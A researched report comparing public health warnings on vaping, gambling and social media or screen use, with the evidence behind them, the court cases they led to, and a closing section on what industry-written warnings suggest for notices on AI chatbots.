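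CDC had some reason to issue a broad warning. People were dying, a minority of patients denied using cannabis, and a narrow warning that turned out to be wrong could have led people to use the products that were causing the illness. But the broad warning was less useful to the people most at risk. It gave teenagers with black-market THC cartridges much the same advice as former smokers with legal nicotine vapes, who might go back to cigarettes if they stopped vaping. Some governments also acted on the warning. On 24 September 2019, Governor Charlie Baker of Massachusetts banned the sale of all vaping products in the state, including nicotine and cannabis products. He planned the ban to last four months but ended it in December.

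CDC's name for the illness, "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury", remained in use after its general advice ended. The name mentions vaping but not cannabis or the additive.

### Did the warnings stop smokers from switching?

Most scientists agree that smokers who switch completely to e-cigarettes expose themselves to far fewer toxic chemicals, because nothing burns. Adams wrote in his advisory that a complete switch might reduce the risk for adult smokers, but the public increasingly believed otherwise.

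This trend began before both the advisory and the outbreak. *Changing Perceptions of Harm of e-Cigarette vs Cigarette Use Among Adults* (Jidong Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared two national surveys. In one, the share of adults who thought e-cigarettes were as harmful as cigarettes rose from 11.5% in 2012 to 36.4% in 2017. In the other, the share who thought they were less harmful fell from 50.7% to 34.5%.

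Priti Bandi and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Harm Perceptions of E-Cigarettes Versus Cigarettes*, tracked responses to a national survey over the next three years. The share of respondents who thought vaping was as harmful as smoking stayed a little above a third, while the share who thought it was more harmful grew.

| What US adults thought of e-cigarettes compared with cigarettes | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
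|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful | 6.8% | 12.8% | 28.3% |
| Less harmful | 17.6% | 15.3% | 11.4% |
| Didn't know | 38.2% | 34.2% | 24.8% |

The 2019 survey took place in the first months of that year, after the FDA's "epidemic" announcement and Adams's advisory but before news of the lung injuries. By then, the share of people who thought vaping was worse than smoking had already nearly doubled. It more than doubled again after the outbreak. News of the injuries is the obvious explanation for the second increase, but the figures can't separate the effect of CDC's advice from that of the reported deaths, which would have frightened people even without the advice.

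It is harder to establish whether these beliefs kept people smoking. Alexander Persoskie and colleagues (2019), most of them at the FDA, followed adults who both smoked and vaped. Among those who thought e-cigarettes were less harmful than cigarettes, 7.5% had switched entirely to vaping a year later, compared with 2.7% of the rest. If the belief caused the switching, a warning that makes vaping look as bad as smoking will keep some smokers from quitting. Fifteen past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco made a version of this argument in 2021, in *Balancing Consideration of the Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes*. They thought American officials and journalists had concentrated on the danger to the young and neglected the possible benefit to adult smokers, who are much more likely to die from their habit.

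Health groups that defend the warnings reply that the FDA has never approved an e-cigarette as a quitting aid, and that many adults who vape keep smoking. Adams wrote that most adult vapers in 2018 also smoked, and doing both removes much of the benefit. The survey evidence is also hard to interpret, because smokers who already intend to switch may be more likely to believe that vaping is safer. Their belief would then partly reflect their intention rather than cause it.

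Sales figures don't establish whether the warnings drove vapers back to cigarettes. US cigarette sales rose by 0.4% in 2020, the first increase in 20 years, and some researchers attributed this to frightened vapers returning to tobacco. But 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, when people were under stress, at home, and spending less on other things. The warnings probably deterred some smokers from switching to vaping. Clinical trials have found that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do, so the harm per deterred smoker could be high, but there is no good estimate of how many were deterred.

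None of this means that the warnings to teenagers were wrong, since a pupil who has never smoked gains nothing from a safer substitute for cigarettes. But adult smokers hear the same announcement, and the word "epidemic" reaches more people than a few careful sentences about those smokers in the body of an advisory.

### Can a company hold an agency to its own guidance?

Companies paid close attention to the FDA's non-binding guidance because the agency decided which e-cigarettes could stay on sale. A dispute over that guidance reached the Supreme Court as *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. Triton and Vapetasia, the companies in the case, made liquids for refillable devices in flavours such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". They applied for authorization in September 2020, the deadline a court had set after public health groups challenged the FDA's delay.

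FDA officials had told applicants in presentations and guidance that no specific type of study was necessary and that their marketing plans would be critical to the agency's review. In September 2021 the FDA rejected both companies' applications because they had not shown, through a randomized trial, a study following users over time or similarly strong evidence, that their sweet flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. The reviewers had not evaluated the marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency". The companies said that the FDA had changed the rules after they applied, and the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed.

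On 2 April 2025 all nine justices set that decision aside. They applied the change-in-position doctrine, which lets an agency change a policy if it shows that it knows it is doing so, gives good reasons, and takes account of anyone who has seriously relied on the old one. They found that the FDA hadn't changed its position on scientific evidence, comparisons between flavours, or types of device, mostly because it had never committed to one. Alito wrote that the agency had been "feeling its way toward a final stance". Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought this description unfair, because in her view the FDA had reasonably given applicants some flexibility.

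The ruling left open whether agencies are free to abandon their guidance. In a footnote, the justices said that they had usually applied the doctrine to positions an agency took in a more formal setting. Neither side disputed that it covers non-binding guidance, so they assumed that it did without deciding. They also didn't excuse the FDA's refusal to look at the marketing plans. The agency did not contest that this was an error but disputed whether it mattered, and the justices sent that question back to the Fifth Circuit.

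A company that relies on guidance is in a weak position after *Wages*. The vaguer the guidance, the harder it is to show that the agency departed from it. The two companies in the case had read the FDA's 2020 enforcement priorities as favouring refillable devices over cartridges, but the Court held that a belief about how an agency will use its discretion isn't a serious reliance interest. An advisory gives companies even less to rely on. The Surgeon General doesn't rule on applications, so a company that followed an advisory and then saw it reversed would have no decision to challenge.

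The FDA soon applied its own standard flexibly. On 5 May 2026 it authorized the first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, made by Glas. According to *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026), the agency acknowledged in a memo that the mango and blueberry versions did not help smokers significantly more than tobacco-flavoured ones. The FDA reasoned that they didn't have to, because users must unlock the device with proof of age, which made young people unlikely to use it.

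Three months later the Fifth Circuit took up an argument that the Supreme Court had declined to consider. In *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), three judges held that the flavour comparison had worked as a binding rule, whatever the FDA called it, so the agency should have sought public comment first. They relied on internal memos and on the FDA's record of denying applications that lacked the comparison. They cancelled the denials and told the agency to reconsider the standard, adopt it properly or find another lawful course.

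In *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026), Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented the companies, stresses that its victory was limited. The decision doesn't authorize any product, and the FDA may still weigh evidence comparing flavours. But within the Fifth Circuit, an agency that treats its informal expectations as compulsory now risks losing in court if it hasn't followed the procedure for making them binding.

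## What do gambling warnings show when the industry helps to write them?

Health authorities started the warnings about smoking and vaping, though the tobacco industry later helped to weaken the cigarette label. Betting companies themselves started many of the gambling messages that customers see. These messages are part of what the industry calls responsible gambling, in which companies offer tools such as spending limits and customers are responsible for using them. British bookmakers adopted the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", and the American Gaming Association, the US casino industry's trade body, uses "Have a game plan". *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* quotes "keep the fun in the game" from Ontario and "so that gambling remains a game" from Switzerland. None of these slogans mentions debt, addiction or suicide.

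### A slogan from four bookmakers

In 2014 William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power, then among Britain's largest gambling companies, founded the Senet Group in response to public concern about gambling advertising. The group called itself independent, but the industry paid for it and held two of the five seats on its board. In 2015 it launched the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", using an advertising agency that also worked for gambling and alcohol companies. By 2018 about 40% of UK gambling companies displayed it.

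In *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, Van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues (2021) analysed the industry group's advertisements, interviews and publications. The slogan showed "FUN" in larger letters than "STOP", and in 2015 the group reduced the difference but did not remove it. One animated advertisement used a puppy chasing its tail to illustrate the advice never to chase losses. The researchers found nothing in the campaign about depression, suicide, homelessness or domestic violence. In a radio interview, the group's chair defended the light tone, arguing that lecturing people can have the opposite effect.

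The Senet Group said that its campaign had helped over a third of regular gamblers control their gambling. Its evidence came from online surveys of about 2,000 adults each, which asked whether they recognized the slogan and whether it had prompted them to gamble more responsibly. Nobody checked the answers against what people actually bet. In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority, which polices British advertising, rejected the group's claim that the campaign reduced harm. The head of the Gambling Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, said he gave little weight to claims about the campaign from "the same marketing team that invented it".

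### What gamblers did when they saw it

Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022) measured betting directly in *Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message*. They ran three preregistered, randomized online experiments between May 2019 and October 2020. They recruited British adults who already did the type of gambling being studied and gave them money to bet with. Participants kept whatever they didn't bet, plus any winnings, so a losing bet cost them money.

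| What participants did | Number who saw the slogan | Number who did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected a series of football bets | 254 | 252 | Accepted 41.3% of bets with the slogan and 37.8% without; not statistically significant |
| Played a commercial online roulette game | 501 in yellow, 500 in black and white | 499 | Yellow slogan: bet 3.64% more of the money available (95% interval 0.00 to 7.27). Black and white: no credible difference |
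| Bet on football | 502 | 501 | No credible difference; the largest gap was a 5.87% higher chance of betting everything with the slogan (95% interval −1.44 to 13.20) |

The slogan did not reduce betting in any of the experiments. In slides on the same experiments, Newall (2020) noted that the strongest effect in each was towards more betting. But the confidence intervals all include or touch zero, so the results look more like no effect than a backfire. Any benefit is likely to be small. In the football experiment with 506 people, the confidence interval extends only as far as a 7% reduction in the odds of accepting a bet.

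Each experiment lasted a single session, and most participants had presumably seen the slogan many times before, so the results can't show whether years of exposure changed anyone's habits. The Senet Group's surveys couldn't show this either.

The Betting and Gaming Council, the trade body that took over the campaign in 2020, changed the slogan to "Take time to think" in 2021. In a roulette experiment reported by Medical Xpress (2023), people who saw the new message spent about as long on each bet, made about as many spins and played for about as long as people who didn't.

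The new slogan, "Take time to think", did better when researchers asked gamblers what they would do. *Lower-risk gambling guidelines* (2022), from the research consultancy BIT (formerly the Behavioural Insights Team), compared it with a tobacco-style warning and with guidelines adapted from Canada, among 2,034 frequent gamblers. More people who saw the slogan said they would spend less time gambling, but the amount of money people said they would spend did not differ between the three messages. The roulette result suggests that stated intentions like these are a poor guide to behaviour.

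### Australia rewrites the message

Australia's governments took control of the wording from the companies in 2023, when they replaced "Gamble responsibly" with seven taglines for online betting companies to rotate through their advertisements, including "Chances are you're about to lose" and "You win some. You lose more". Before the change, Gambling Research Australia (2022), which the governments fund, ran focus groups and a randomized trial. "Chances are you're about to lose" had the strongest impact of the seven, according to *‘Odds Are: They Win’*, an account of a British campaign that people harmed by gambling helped to create.

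Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether Australians have bet less since the taglines changed. Such a study would be hard to do because the new taglines reached the whole country at once and betting companies have kept advertising alongside them. The Australian change shows that a government can make companies carry a blunter message, but it is still unknown whether that message reduces losses.

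### Do messages about odds and losses work better?

Gamblers may respond more to information about their own play than to general advice. In McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019), *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, 45 casual gamblers played a roulette game rigged so that everyone lost overall. Pop-up messages about the player's own spending reduced the size of bets, while generic warnings did no better than control messages. But this was a small pilot with play money.

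*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* covered 1.6 million sessions by about 70,000 players on a real gambling site. Among heavily involved players, 0.67% stopped immediately after a simple pop-up. When the message also compared them with other players and corrected common false beliefs about winning, 1.39% stopped. The share who stopped roughly doubled, but nearly 99 in every 100 still carried on. The two messages went to different players without random assignment, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

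The most recent large trial gives some reason to doubt that messages fail because companies write them. In *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025) showed 4,532 British gamblers a mock gambling site. Some saw new messages that compared gambling to a rollercoaster and presented safety tools as being for everybody. These messages raised the share of people who intended to take a protective step, such as using a safety tool or seeking support, from 21.1% to 24.5%. But they did not do significantly better than a message adapted from a real operator's site that clearly explained the help available. The researchers, who also work at BIT, noted that this message was better than most of what operators publish, which tends to be short slogans. They treated the increase as an upper limit on the real effect, because people don't always do what they intend to do.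 Participants also bet hypothetical money, and the mock site had no promotions to compete with the messages.

Companies can also weaken a message by displaying it badly. Online games in Britain have to disclose information about the odds, but operators had largely been free to choose the format. Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022), in *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels*, found that most used confusing formats and small type and put the information on obscure help screens. A gambler may therefore be very unlikely to see a warning that the law requires.

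Advertising also far outweighs the warnings. A University of Bristol report put the industry's spending on paid advertising in Britain at more than £1.5 billion a year. "Bet Regret", a safer-gambling campaign by the industry-funded charity GambleAware, cost £3.3 million in 2019, or about 0.22% of that. Researchers who compared televised football matches found that people bet 16 to 24% more often during games on a channel with gambling advertisements than during games on one without. *Online Gambling Ads a Monster to Regulate, But It Can Be Done* (Pempus, 2026) describes a review of marketing rules in 13 jurisdictions over 16 years. The researchers concluded that voluntary rules were too easy to get around and that governments needed comprehensive laws.

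### Most of the customers, or most of the money?

In October 2024 a commission convened by the journal *The Lancet Public Health* argued that gambling should be treated as a health problem. In its summary, reproduced in *Gambling as a public health issue (Lancet)* (2024), it calls gambling "not an ordinary kind of leisure". The commission estimated that 448 million adults worldwide are at some risk of harm from gambling and that at least 80 million have a gambling disorder, according to the University of Glasgow's *Lancet Commission*. In Healio's *‘Wake up and take action’ says expert probe on health risks* (2024), Malcolm Sparrow of Harvard, one of the commissioners, urged governments to regulate gambling as they do alcohol and tobacco and to protect their decisions from industry influence. The commission has no official power, so its report, much like an advisory, is not binding.

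The industry replies that most customers play without harm. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2025), Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association acknowledged that gambling is addictive for some people and said the industry had developed its Responsible Gaming messages for that reason. He said some of them are quite direct, such as "you will lose money here". Harry Levant, who leads gambling policy at the Public Health Advocacy Institute and is a recovering gambling addict, answered that the industry had proved unable and unwilling to police itself.

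The commission's figures partly support the industry, because 448 million is roughly one adult in twelve. But a small share of customers can provide a large share of the revenue. WGLT's *Illinois offers ‘fragmented’ response to gambling addiction, internal state report says* (2026) reports that Illinois's growing gambling tax revenue depends in large part on people addicted to betting. If that is right, a warning that worked on the people at greatest risk would lose companies some of their most profitable customers. A company that writes its own warnings therefore has a reason to prefer one that addicted gamblers will ignore.

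The state would lose money as well. American states and localities collected over $18 billion in tax from commercial gaming in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *‘The next opioid epidemic’*, so a government isn't wholly independent either when it writes gambling warnings. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, Connecticut's consumer protection and mental health agencies advised adults who bet to do so "responsibly" and to use the state's licensed platforms, though the consumer protection commissioner also suggested that people might skip the bet and just enjoy the game (Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection, 2026).

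Britain has tried to stop gambling companies from influencing the warnings they pay for. Until 2025 the companies decided how much to give to research, prevention and treatment, and most of the money went through GambleAware. Since April 2025 a statutory levy has taken between 0.1% and 1.1% of what each company keeps after paying out winnings, depending on the type of gambling. The government expects the levy to raise about £100 million a year, with half going to treatment through the National Health Service, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The industry still pays but no longer chooses who receives the money. The government has also said it intends to replace industry-funded messages with independent ones that researchers have tested. Until it does, we can't learn from the levy whether independent messages work better.

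### Sports betting in the US, without an advisory

In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from allowing sports betting. The number of states with sportsbooks, the companies that take these bets, rose from one in 2017 to 38 in 2024, according to figures quoted by the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling in *Columbia School of Public Health Declares Gambling Addiction*. Nobody knows how many Americans now have a gambling problem, because there has been too little research.

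The Surgeon General's office does not appear to have issued an advisory on gambling by December 2026. Its list of publication topics, which HHS last reviewed in May 2026, has no gambling heading. The office's May 2026 advisory on screens mentions online gambling only in passing, among behaviours that "are emerging". Jerome Adams, who issued the 2018 vaping advisory, called sports betting "the new opioid crisis" in a social media post after leaving office, as *Ex-U.S. Surgeon General Calls Sports Betting 'New Opioid Crisis'* reports.

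State health departments have gone a little further. The Oregon Health Authority, in *March is Problem Gambling Awareness Month* (2026), told residents that sports betting can have serious consequences and listed the signs of a problem. The Massachusetts health department put up posters at Brandeis University asking students whether a friend was always on betting apps, according to The Justice's *Anti-sports betting posters seen on campus amid epidemic of college student interest* (2025). These are awareness campaigns, and no state health authority seems to have published a formal advisory with findings and recommendations for the companies. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and the state's gaming bodies issued a consumer advisory in June, but it was about illegal operators and steered people towards legal ones.

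Members of Congress have proposed limits on sports betting without waiting for a health finding. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Bet Act* (2025) would ban sports betting except in states whose programmes meet federal standards. According to a fact sheet from Rep. Paul Tonko's office (2025), operators could not accept credit cards or more than five deposits from a customer in 24 hours. They would have to check that a customer could afford to bet more than $1,000 in a day or $10,000 in 30 days, and they could not use AI to track gamblers' habits and send them personal offers. The same bill would require a Surgeon General's report on sports betting, whereas with smoking, the report came first and Congress acted on it.

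The bill has not become law, and its House sponsor was still campaigning for it in October 2026. *I'm Fighting to Hold Betting Companies Accountable* (Tonko, 2026) quotes a former DraftKings analyst on the companies' strategy: "If you lose more, we give you more, so you keep playing more." It also describes a man who died by suicide at 24 and whose phone was still receiving betting promotions a month later. Other bills are more modest. One would fund treatment and prevention from an existing federal tax on sports bets, which raised an estimated $300 million or more in the 2025 fiscal year (National Council on Problem Gambling, *Most Americans See Gambling Addiction as a Public Health Issue*). Another would order the first federal study of gambling disorder (Dawson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill calls for first federal study on gambling disorder*).

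Lawsuits have also gone ahead without an advisory, and they focus on marketing. The Public Health Advocacy Institute sued DraftKings in Massachusetts in 2023 over a $1,000 sign-up bonus whose terms it called misleading. Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel in 2025, alleging that the companies used customers' data to target people with gambling problems. Courts and juries may still hold the gambler responsible, a difficulty that smokers also faced for decades. In 2024 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a compulsive gambler's claims against the companies behind BetMGM because the state's casino laws did not require the companies to stop him betting. A slogan that tells customers to stop when it's no longer fun may help a company argue to a jury that the gambler is responsible, as the label on cigarette packs helped tobacco companies argue that smokers were.

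In October 2026 New Jersey changed its rules to become the first state that requires operators to monitor customers' betting data for signs of addiction and respond with warnings in a three-phase process, according to WTKS's *New Jersey Mandates Gambling Addiction Warnings* (2026). This puts into law the idea behind the pop-up experiments, that a warning should depend on what the person has been doing. It's too early to know the results.

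### What this means for notices AI companies write

AI companies are in much the same position as British bookmakers in 2014. They write the notices on their own products, decide where to put them, and hold the data on what users do next. OpenAI, for example, warns ChatGPT users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. This notice is franker than a betting slogan because it names a fault in the product, but like the slogan, it leaves the user to deal with the problem.

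The gambling trials are only weak evidence that independent authors write more effective messages, since BIT's new wording did no better than an operator's clear explanation of the help available. Authorship seems to matter more for which harms get mentioned. The Senet Group's campaign did not mention suicide or how the products themselves might cause harm. A chatbot company might similarly find it easier to warn about wrong answers than about users becoming dependent on a companion chatbot, especially if it earns more when people use it longer. The incentive to leave out such harms is probably weaker for a company that charges a flat subscription than for a bookmaker, whose income comes directly from customers' losses.

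If the pop-up results carry over to chatbots, a notice telling people how many hours they spent talking to a companion chatbot that week should work better than a general reminder to take breaks. This is a guess based on a small pilot and a non-randomized study, both from a different industry.

The case for independent testing is much stronger. The Senet Group's own surveys suggested that its slogan had helped over a third of regular gamblers, while outside researchers who watched people bet found no benefit. The slot-machine study shows that researchers can measure a warning's effect on real customers if they have a company's session records. An AI company could allow the same kind of test by showing a notice to only some users and giving outside researchers anonymized usage data.

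## How much evidence did the social media and screen-time advisories rest on?

Two administrations issued advisories on social media and screen use while researchers were still debating whether these products make teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers simply use them more. Murthy's office published the social media advisory in May 2023, and HHS, under Kennedy, published the screen-use advisory in May 2026. Both acknowledged that the science was incomplete but stated that children don't have "the luxury of waiting" for the rest of it. By contrast, Luther Terry warned the country about cigarettes only after a committee had reviewed more than 7,000 articles.

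### Two advisories, three years apart

| | Social media, May 2023 | Screen use, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Nobody has shown social media to be safe enough for children, and there are signs of a serious risk to their mental health | There is enough evidence of potential harm, mental and physical, to justify action |
| Main evidence | A study that followed adolescents, a natural experiment in colleges, two randomized trials in young adults and adults, and many correlational studies | Reviews and single studies, most of them observational |
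| Stated limits | Not an exhaustive review; most research correlational and on young adults or adults; cause may run both ways | Not a formal systematic review; most evidence observational; findings mixed |
| Main requests to companies | Independent safety assessments, data for researchers, safest settings by default | A warning before each use, no features that maximize screen time, safest settings by default |

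The Office of the Surgeon General's *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) argues that the burden of proof should fall on the platforms, which should have to meet a safety standard as toys, cars and medicines do. It does not conclude that social media harms most of its young users. Statutes impose the standards for those other products, and an advisory can't shift the burden of proof in the same way. But the companies would find the argument hard to answer, because they hold much of the data that could show their products to be safe, and scientists had long complained that they wouldn't share it.

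The best evidence on teenagers came from a study that followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety, after the researchers adjusted for their mental health at the start. That adjustment partly addresses the concern that poor mental health leads teenagers to use social media more. Eighth and tenth graders averaged 3.5 hours a day, so the finding was about ordinary use.

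The stronger evidence on causation came from people older than adolescents. Researchers compared US colleges that got a new platform (Facebook, though the advisory doesn't name it) at different dates. After it arrived, depression among students rose 9% over its earlier level and anxiety rose 12%. The order in which colleges got the platform presumably had little to do with their students' moods, so the platform is a plausible cause. In one of the randomized trials, students who limited social media to 30 minutes a day for three weeks became less depressed. In the other, people who left a platform for four weeks improved their well-being by 25 to 40% as much as people typically do with psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. Murthy's office reasoned that if college students suffered, younger adolescents might suffer more, which is a sensible guess that none of these three studies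 tested.

Murthy spoke more firmly in public than his office wrote. He tweeted, "We know enough now to take action" (Meyer, *Take action and protect our kids*, 2023), and said he was concerned that social media is "an important driver" of a national mental health crisis among the young (Campus Safety, *Surgeon General Warns of Social Media Impact on Youth Mental Health*, 2023). Mike Masnick complained in Techdirt's *A Deeper Look At The Surgeon General's Report* (2023) that reporters had made the advisory sound far more definite than it was, and that evidence of a causal effect was lacking. He was largely right about the lack of causal evidence for adolescents, but the college study and the two trials provide such evidence for adults.

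The 2026 advisory is much broader, listing risks to language, sleep, weight, eyesight, posture, grades and mental health, from birth to 18 and from any kind of screen. HHS described its method as a "substantial review" drawn from electronic searches and experts' suggestions, almost the same words Murthy's office had used. It did not fix its search terms and selection rules beforehand, as researchers do in a formal systematic review so that they can't just pick the studies that suit them. It relied instead on the precautionary principle, under which officials may act against a risk before all the evidence is in.

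The support for particular claims varies widely. HHS cited several large meta-analyses and a randomized trial of cutting smartphone use. But four of its 68 references are unpublished papers under review at *Public Health Reports*, the Surgeon General's own journal, and Haridopolos is an author of one of them. HHS relied on the other three for claims that high-school pupils who use social media heavily drink and smoke more, have worse heart health and get fewer good grades. It also suggested that wavelengths other than blue light might disturb sleep, citing a plan for a review of radio waves and cell chemistry. The plan contains no results. HHS used a full-page graphic to warn that almost 40% of children will be short-sighted by 2050, but that is a forecast of short-sightedness from every cause.

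HHS cited hardly any evidence on chatbots. It wrote one sentence about the risks of companion AI to mental and physical well-being, and cited only a three-page article in the medical journal *JAMA* on people who turn to chatbots for mental health support. It also advised policymakers to investigate chatbots, which the article comes closer to supporting.

HHS also did not give the size of any effect it warned about. A parent can learn from the advisory that heavier screen use goes with more depression, but not whether the difference is large or barely detectable. HHS nonetheless suggested a limit of two hours a day for everyone aged 6 to 18, and older children and teenagers average four or more. Britain's Chief Medical Officers had declined in 2019 to set a limit.

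Murthy's office had mainly wanted companies to open themselves to scrutiny, while HHS focused on changes to their products. HHS asked companies to turn off notifications on children's accounts, stop strangers from messaging children, and add a bedtime mode and a school mode. It also asked them to eliminate infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms and then, a page later, to let users opt out of those features. HHS cited no study for any of its requests to companies, including the one for a warning before each use.

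### Who wrote the screen advisory?

The post of Surgeon General had been empty since January 2025, according to The Star's *A vacant surgeon general's office issues a warning about screen time* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Officials from the Surgeon General's office and elsewhere in HHS wrote the screen-time advisory, among them Haridopolos and Stefanie Spear, a close adviser to Kennedy. The advisory lists three doctors and two of Kennedy's advisers as its leadership. HHS thanked outside experts without naming them. Murthy's office didn't name its outside experts either, but it listed the CDC and two of the National Institutes of Health among its contributors.

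HHS disclosed that it had used ChatGPT-5.3 for "text editing purposes" and said it had verified every reference. Two links in the reference list carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it supplies, which suggests someone also used it to look things up. The links go to an archived White House page and a bill in Congress, so the tags are no reason to doubt the science. Editing with a chatbot doesn't weaken the evidence, though readers can't tell how much of the wording it changed.

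Because of the vacancy, no Senate-confirmed doctor had staked their reputation on the judgment that the evidence was sufficient, though the vacancy didn't weaken the evidence either. A committee advanced Nicole Saphier's nomination by only 12 votes to 11 in September (AP, 2026), and the full Senate does not appear to have confirmed her by early December.

### Does social media make teenagers depressed?

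Researchers agree that bullying, sexual extortion and violent images online harm children. In Instagram's own survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Researchers disagree about less direct effects, especially depression and anxiety.

The best-known case for a causal effect comes from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) assembles seven lines of evidence, from surveys and leaked company documents to randomized trials. They conclude that the platforms are not safe for teenagers today, and that social media was a substantial cause of the rise in adolescent mental illness in many Western countries during the 2010s. They tell readers that they are arguing for the prosecution, and they concede that the second claim is harder to show, because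 experiments run now can't by themselves settle what caused a trend that began over a decade ago.

Candice Odgers, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, who studies the health effects of screen use, told the *Times* that much of the same research suggests children who are already struggling spend more time online, and that social media use is not a major predictor of who will develop problems. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, thought the 2026 advisory was "a little too certain".

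Three recent meta-analyses estimated the size of the link. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), the first reference in the HHS advisory, pooled studies that followed children over time. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled randomized trials. *Psychological “effects” of digital technology* covers digital use in general.

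| Review | What it pooled | Link with depression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Teague and colleagues | 153 studies that followed children over time, on many outcomes | Correlation of 0.09 with social media use (0.06 to 0.12) |
| May and colleagues | 10 randomized trials with 1,491 people, average age 24 | Using less social media cut symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.41) |
| *Psychological “effects” of digital technology* | Studies of digital use in general | Correlation of 0.21 after correction for publication bias (0.09 to 0.33) |

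A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.09 means that about 53 in 100 heavier-than-average users have above-average depression scores, compared with 47 in 100 lighter users. That difference is too small to identify the depressed teenagers in a classroom from their phone records.

Two details in Teague and colleagues' work support Odgers. Only about a fifth of the results they pooled controlled for how the child was doing at the start, so most can't rule out that the child's problems came first. The link with depression was also stronger in studies that followed children for a year or less (0.12) than in those that ran for more than three years (0.03), whereas harm that built up over the years would tend to show the opposite pattern. But the link remained when the researchers kept only the good-quality studies,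 and it was stronger at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11. They regard it as comparable to the effects of physical inactivity or a poor diet. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) said that even these weak results were probably "spuriously high" because of flaws in the method.

The trials address reverse causation directly, since the researchers decided who would cut down. But the participants were mostly women in their twenties, not adolescents, and they knew what the researchers had asked them to do, which can affect how people rate their own mood. Such trials might also understate the harm, because they remove one person at a time and can't measure what would happen if everybody left. A teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. In a study that Haidt and Rausch cite, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but were willing to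 pay to give it up if most others on their campus did too.

Even if both sides accepted a small average effect, they could still disagree about whether it matters. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, argues that a shift of 0.09 standard deviations looks trivial but could add up to substantial harm across millions of young users, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026). Suppose that 10% of teenagers are depressed and that social media worsens everyone's score by that much. The share who are depressed would rise to about 11.7%, or more than 300,000 additional people in a country with 20 million teenagers. But other things matter more, such as school belonging. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, life satisfaction differs four times as much between low and high school belonging as between heavy and light social media use, according to CommBox's *World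 Happiness Report 2026* (2026).

Murthy's narrow claim, that nobody had shown social media to be safe enough for children, holds up well against these reviews. HHS's claim is harder to judge because almost anything might count as evidence of "potential" harm. Torous's criticism seems fair given that the document has "Harms" in its title but reports no effect sizes, though it seems less fair given the document's paragraphs of caveats.

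### When is a warning worth the risk of being wrong?

Officials can warn the public before the science is settled. A simple rule is to warn when the probability that the harm is real, times the harm people would avoid by acting on the warning, exceeds the harm a false alarm would do.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 50,000 families act on an advisory and that, if the harm is real, one in 50 of their teenagers avoids a case of depression. Then B is 1,000 cases. A false alarm does damage through things like lost friendships, family rows and lost trust in the office that gave the warning. Suppose one person thinks this damage is as bad as 100 cases of depression and another thinks it is as bad as 400.

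| Invented position | p | B | C | p × B | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced of the harm, false alarm cheap | 0.8 | 1,000 | 100 | 800 | Yes |
| Doubtful of the harm, false alarm cheap | 0.2 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | Yes |
| Convinced of the harm, false alarm costly | 0.8 | 1,000 | 400 | 800 | Yes |
| Doubtful of the harm, false alarm costly | 0.2 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | No |
| Convinced of the harm, but only 1,000 families act | 0.8 | 20 | 100 | 16 | No |

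Strictly, a warning is a false alarm only if the harm isn't real, so one could also multiply C by 1 − p. With these numbers, doing so changes none of the verdicts.

Most of the public argument is about p, but disagreement about C, the cost of a false alarm, matters as much. In this example, a believer and a doubter reach different verdicts only if C is between 200 and 800 cases. Below that range both would warn, and above it neither would. Haidt and Rausch consider the cost of wrongly calling social media unsafe "not very large", mainly that children would wait until 16 to open an account. The expert quoted by the Science Media Centre fears that parents and policymakers will respond with restrictions that "may cause more harm than good". Neither Teague's team nor May's tried to measure that cost. It isn't zero, since 58% of adolescents in a survey that Murthy's office cited said that social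 media helps them feel more accepted, and the office thought online support was especially important for young people from minorities.

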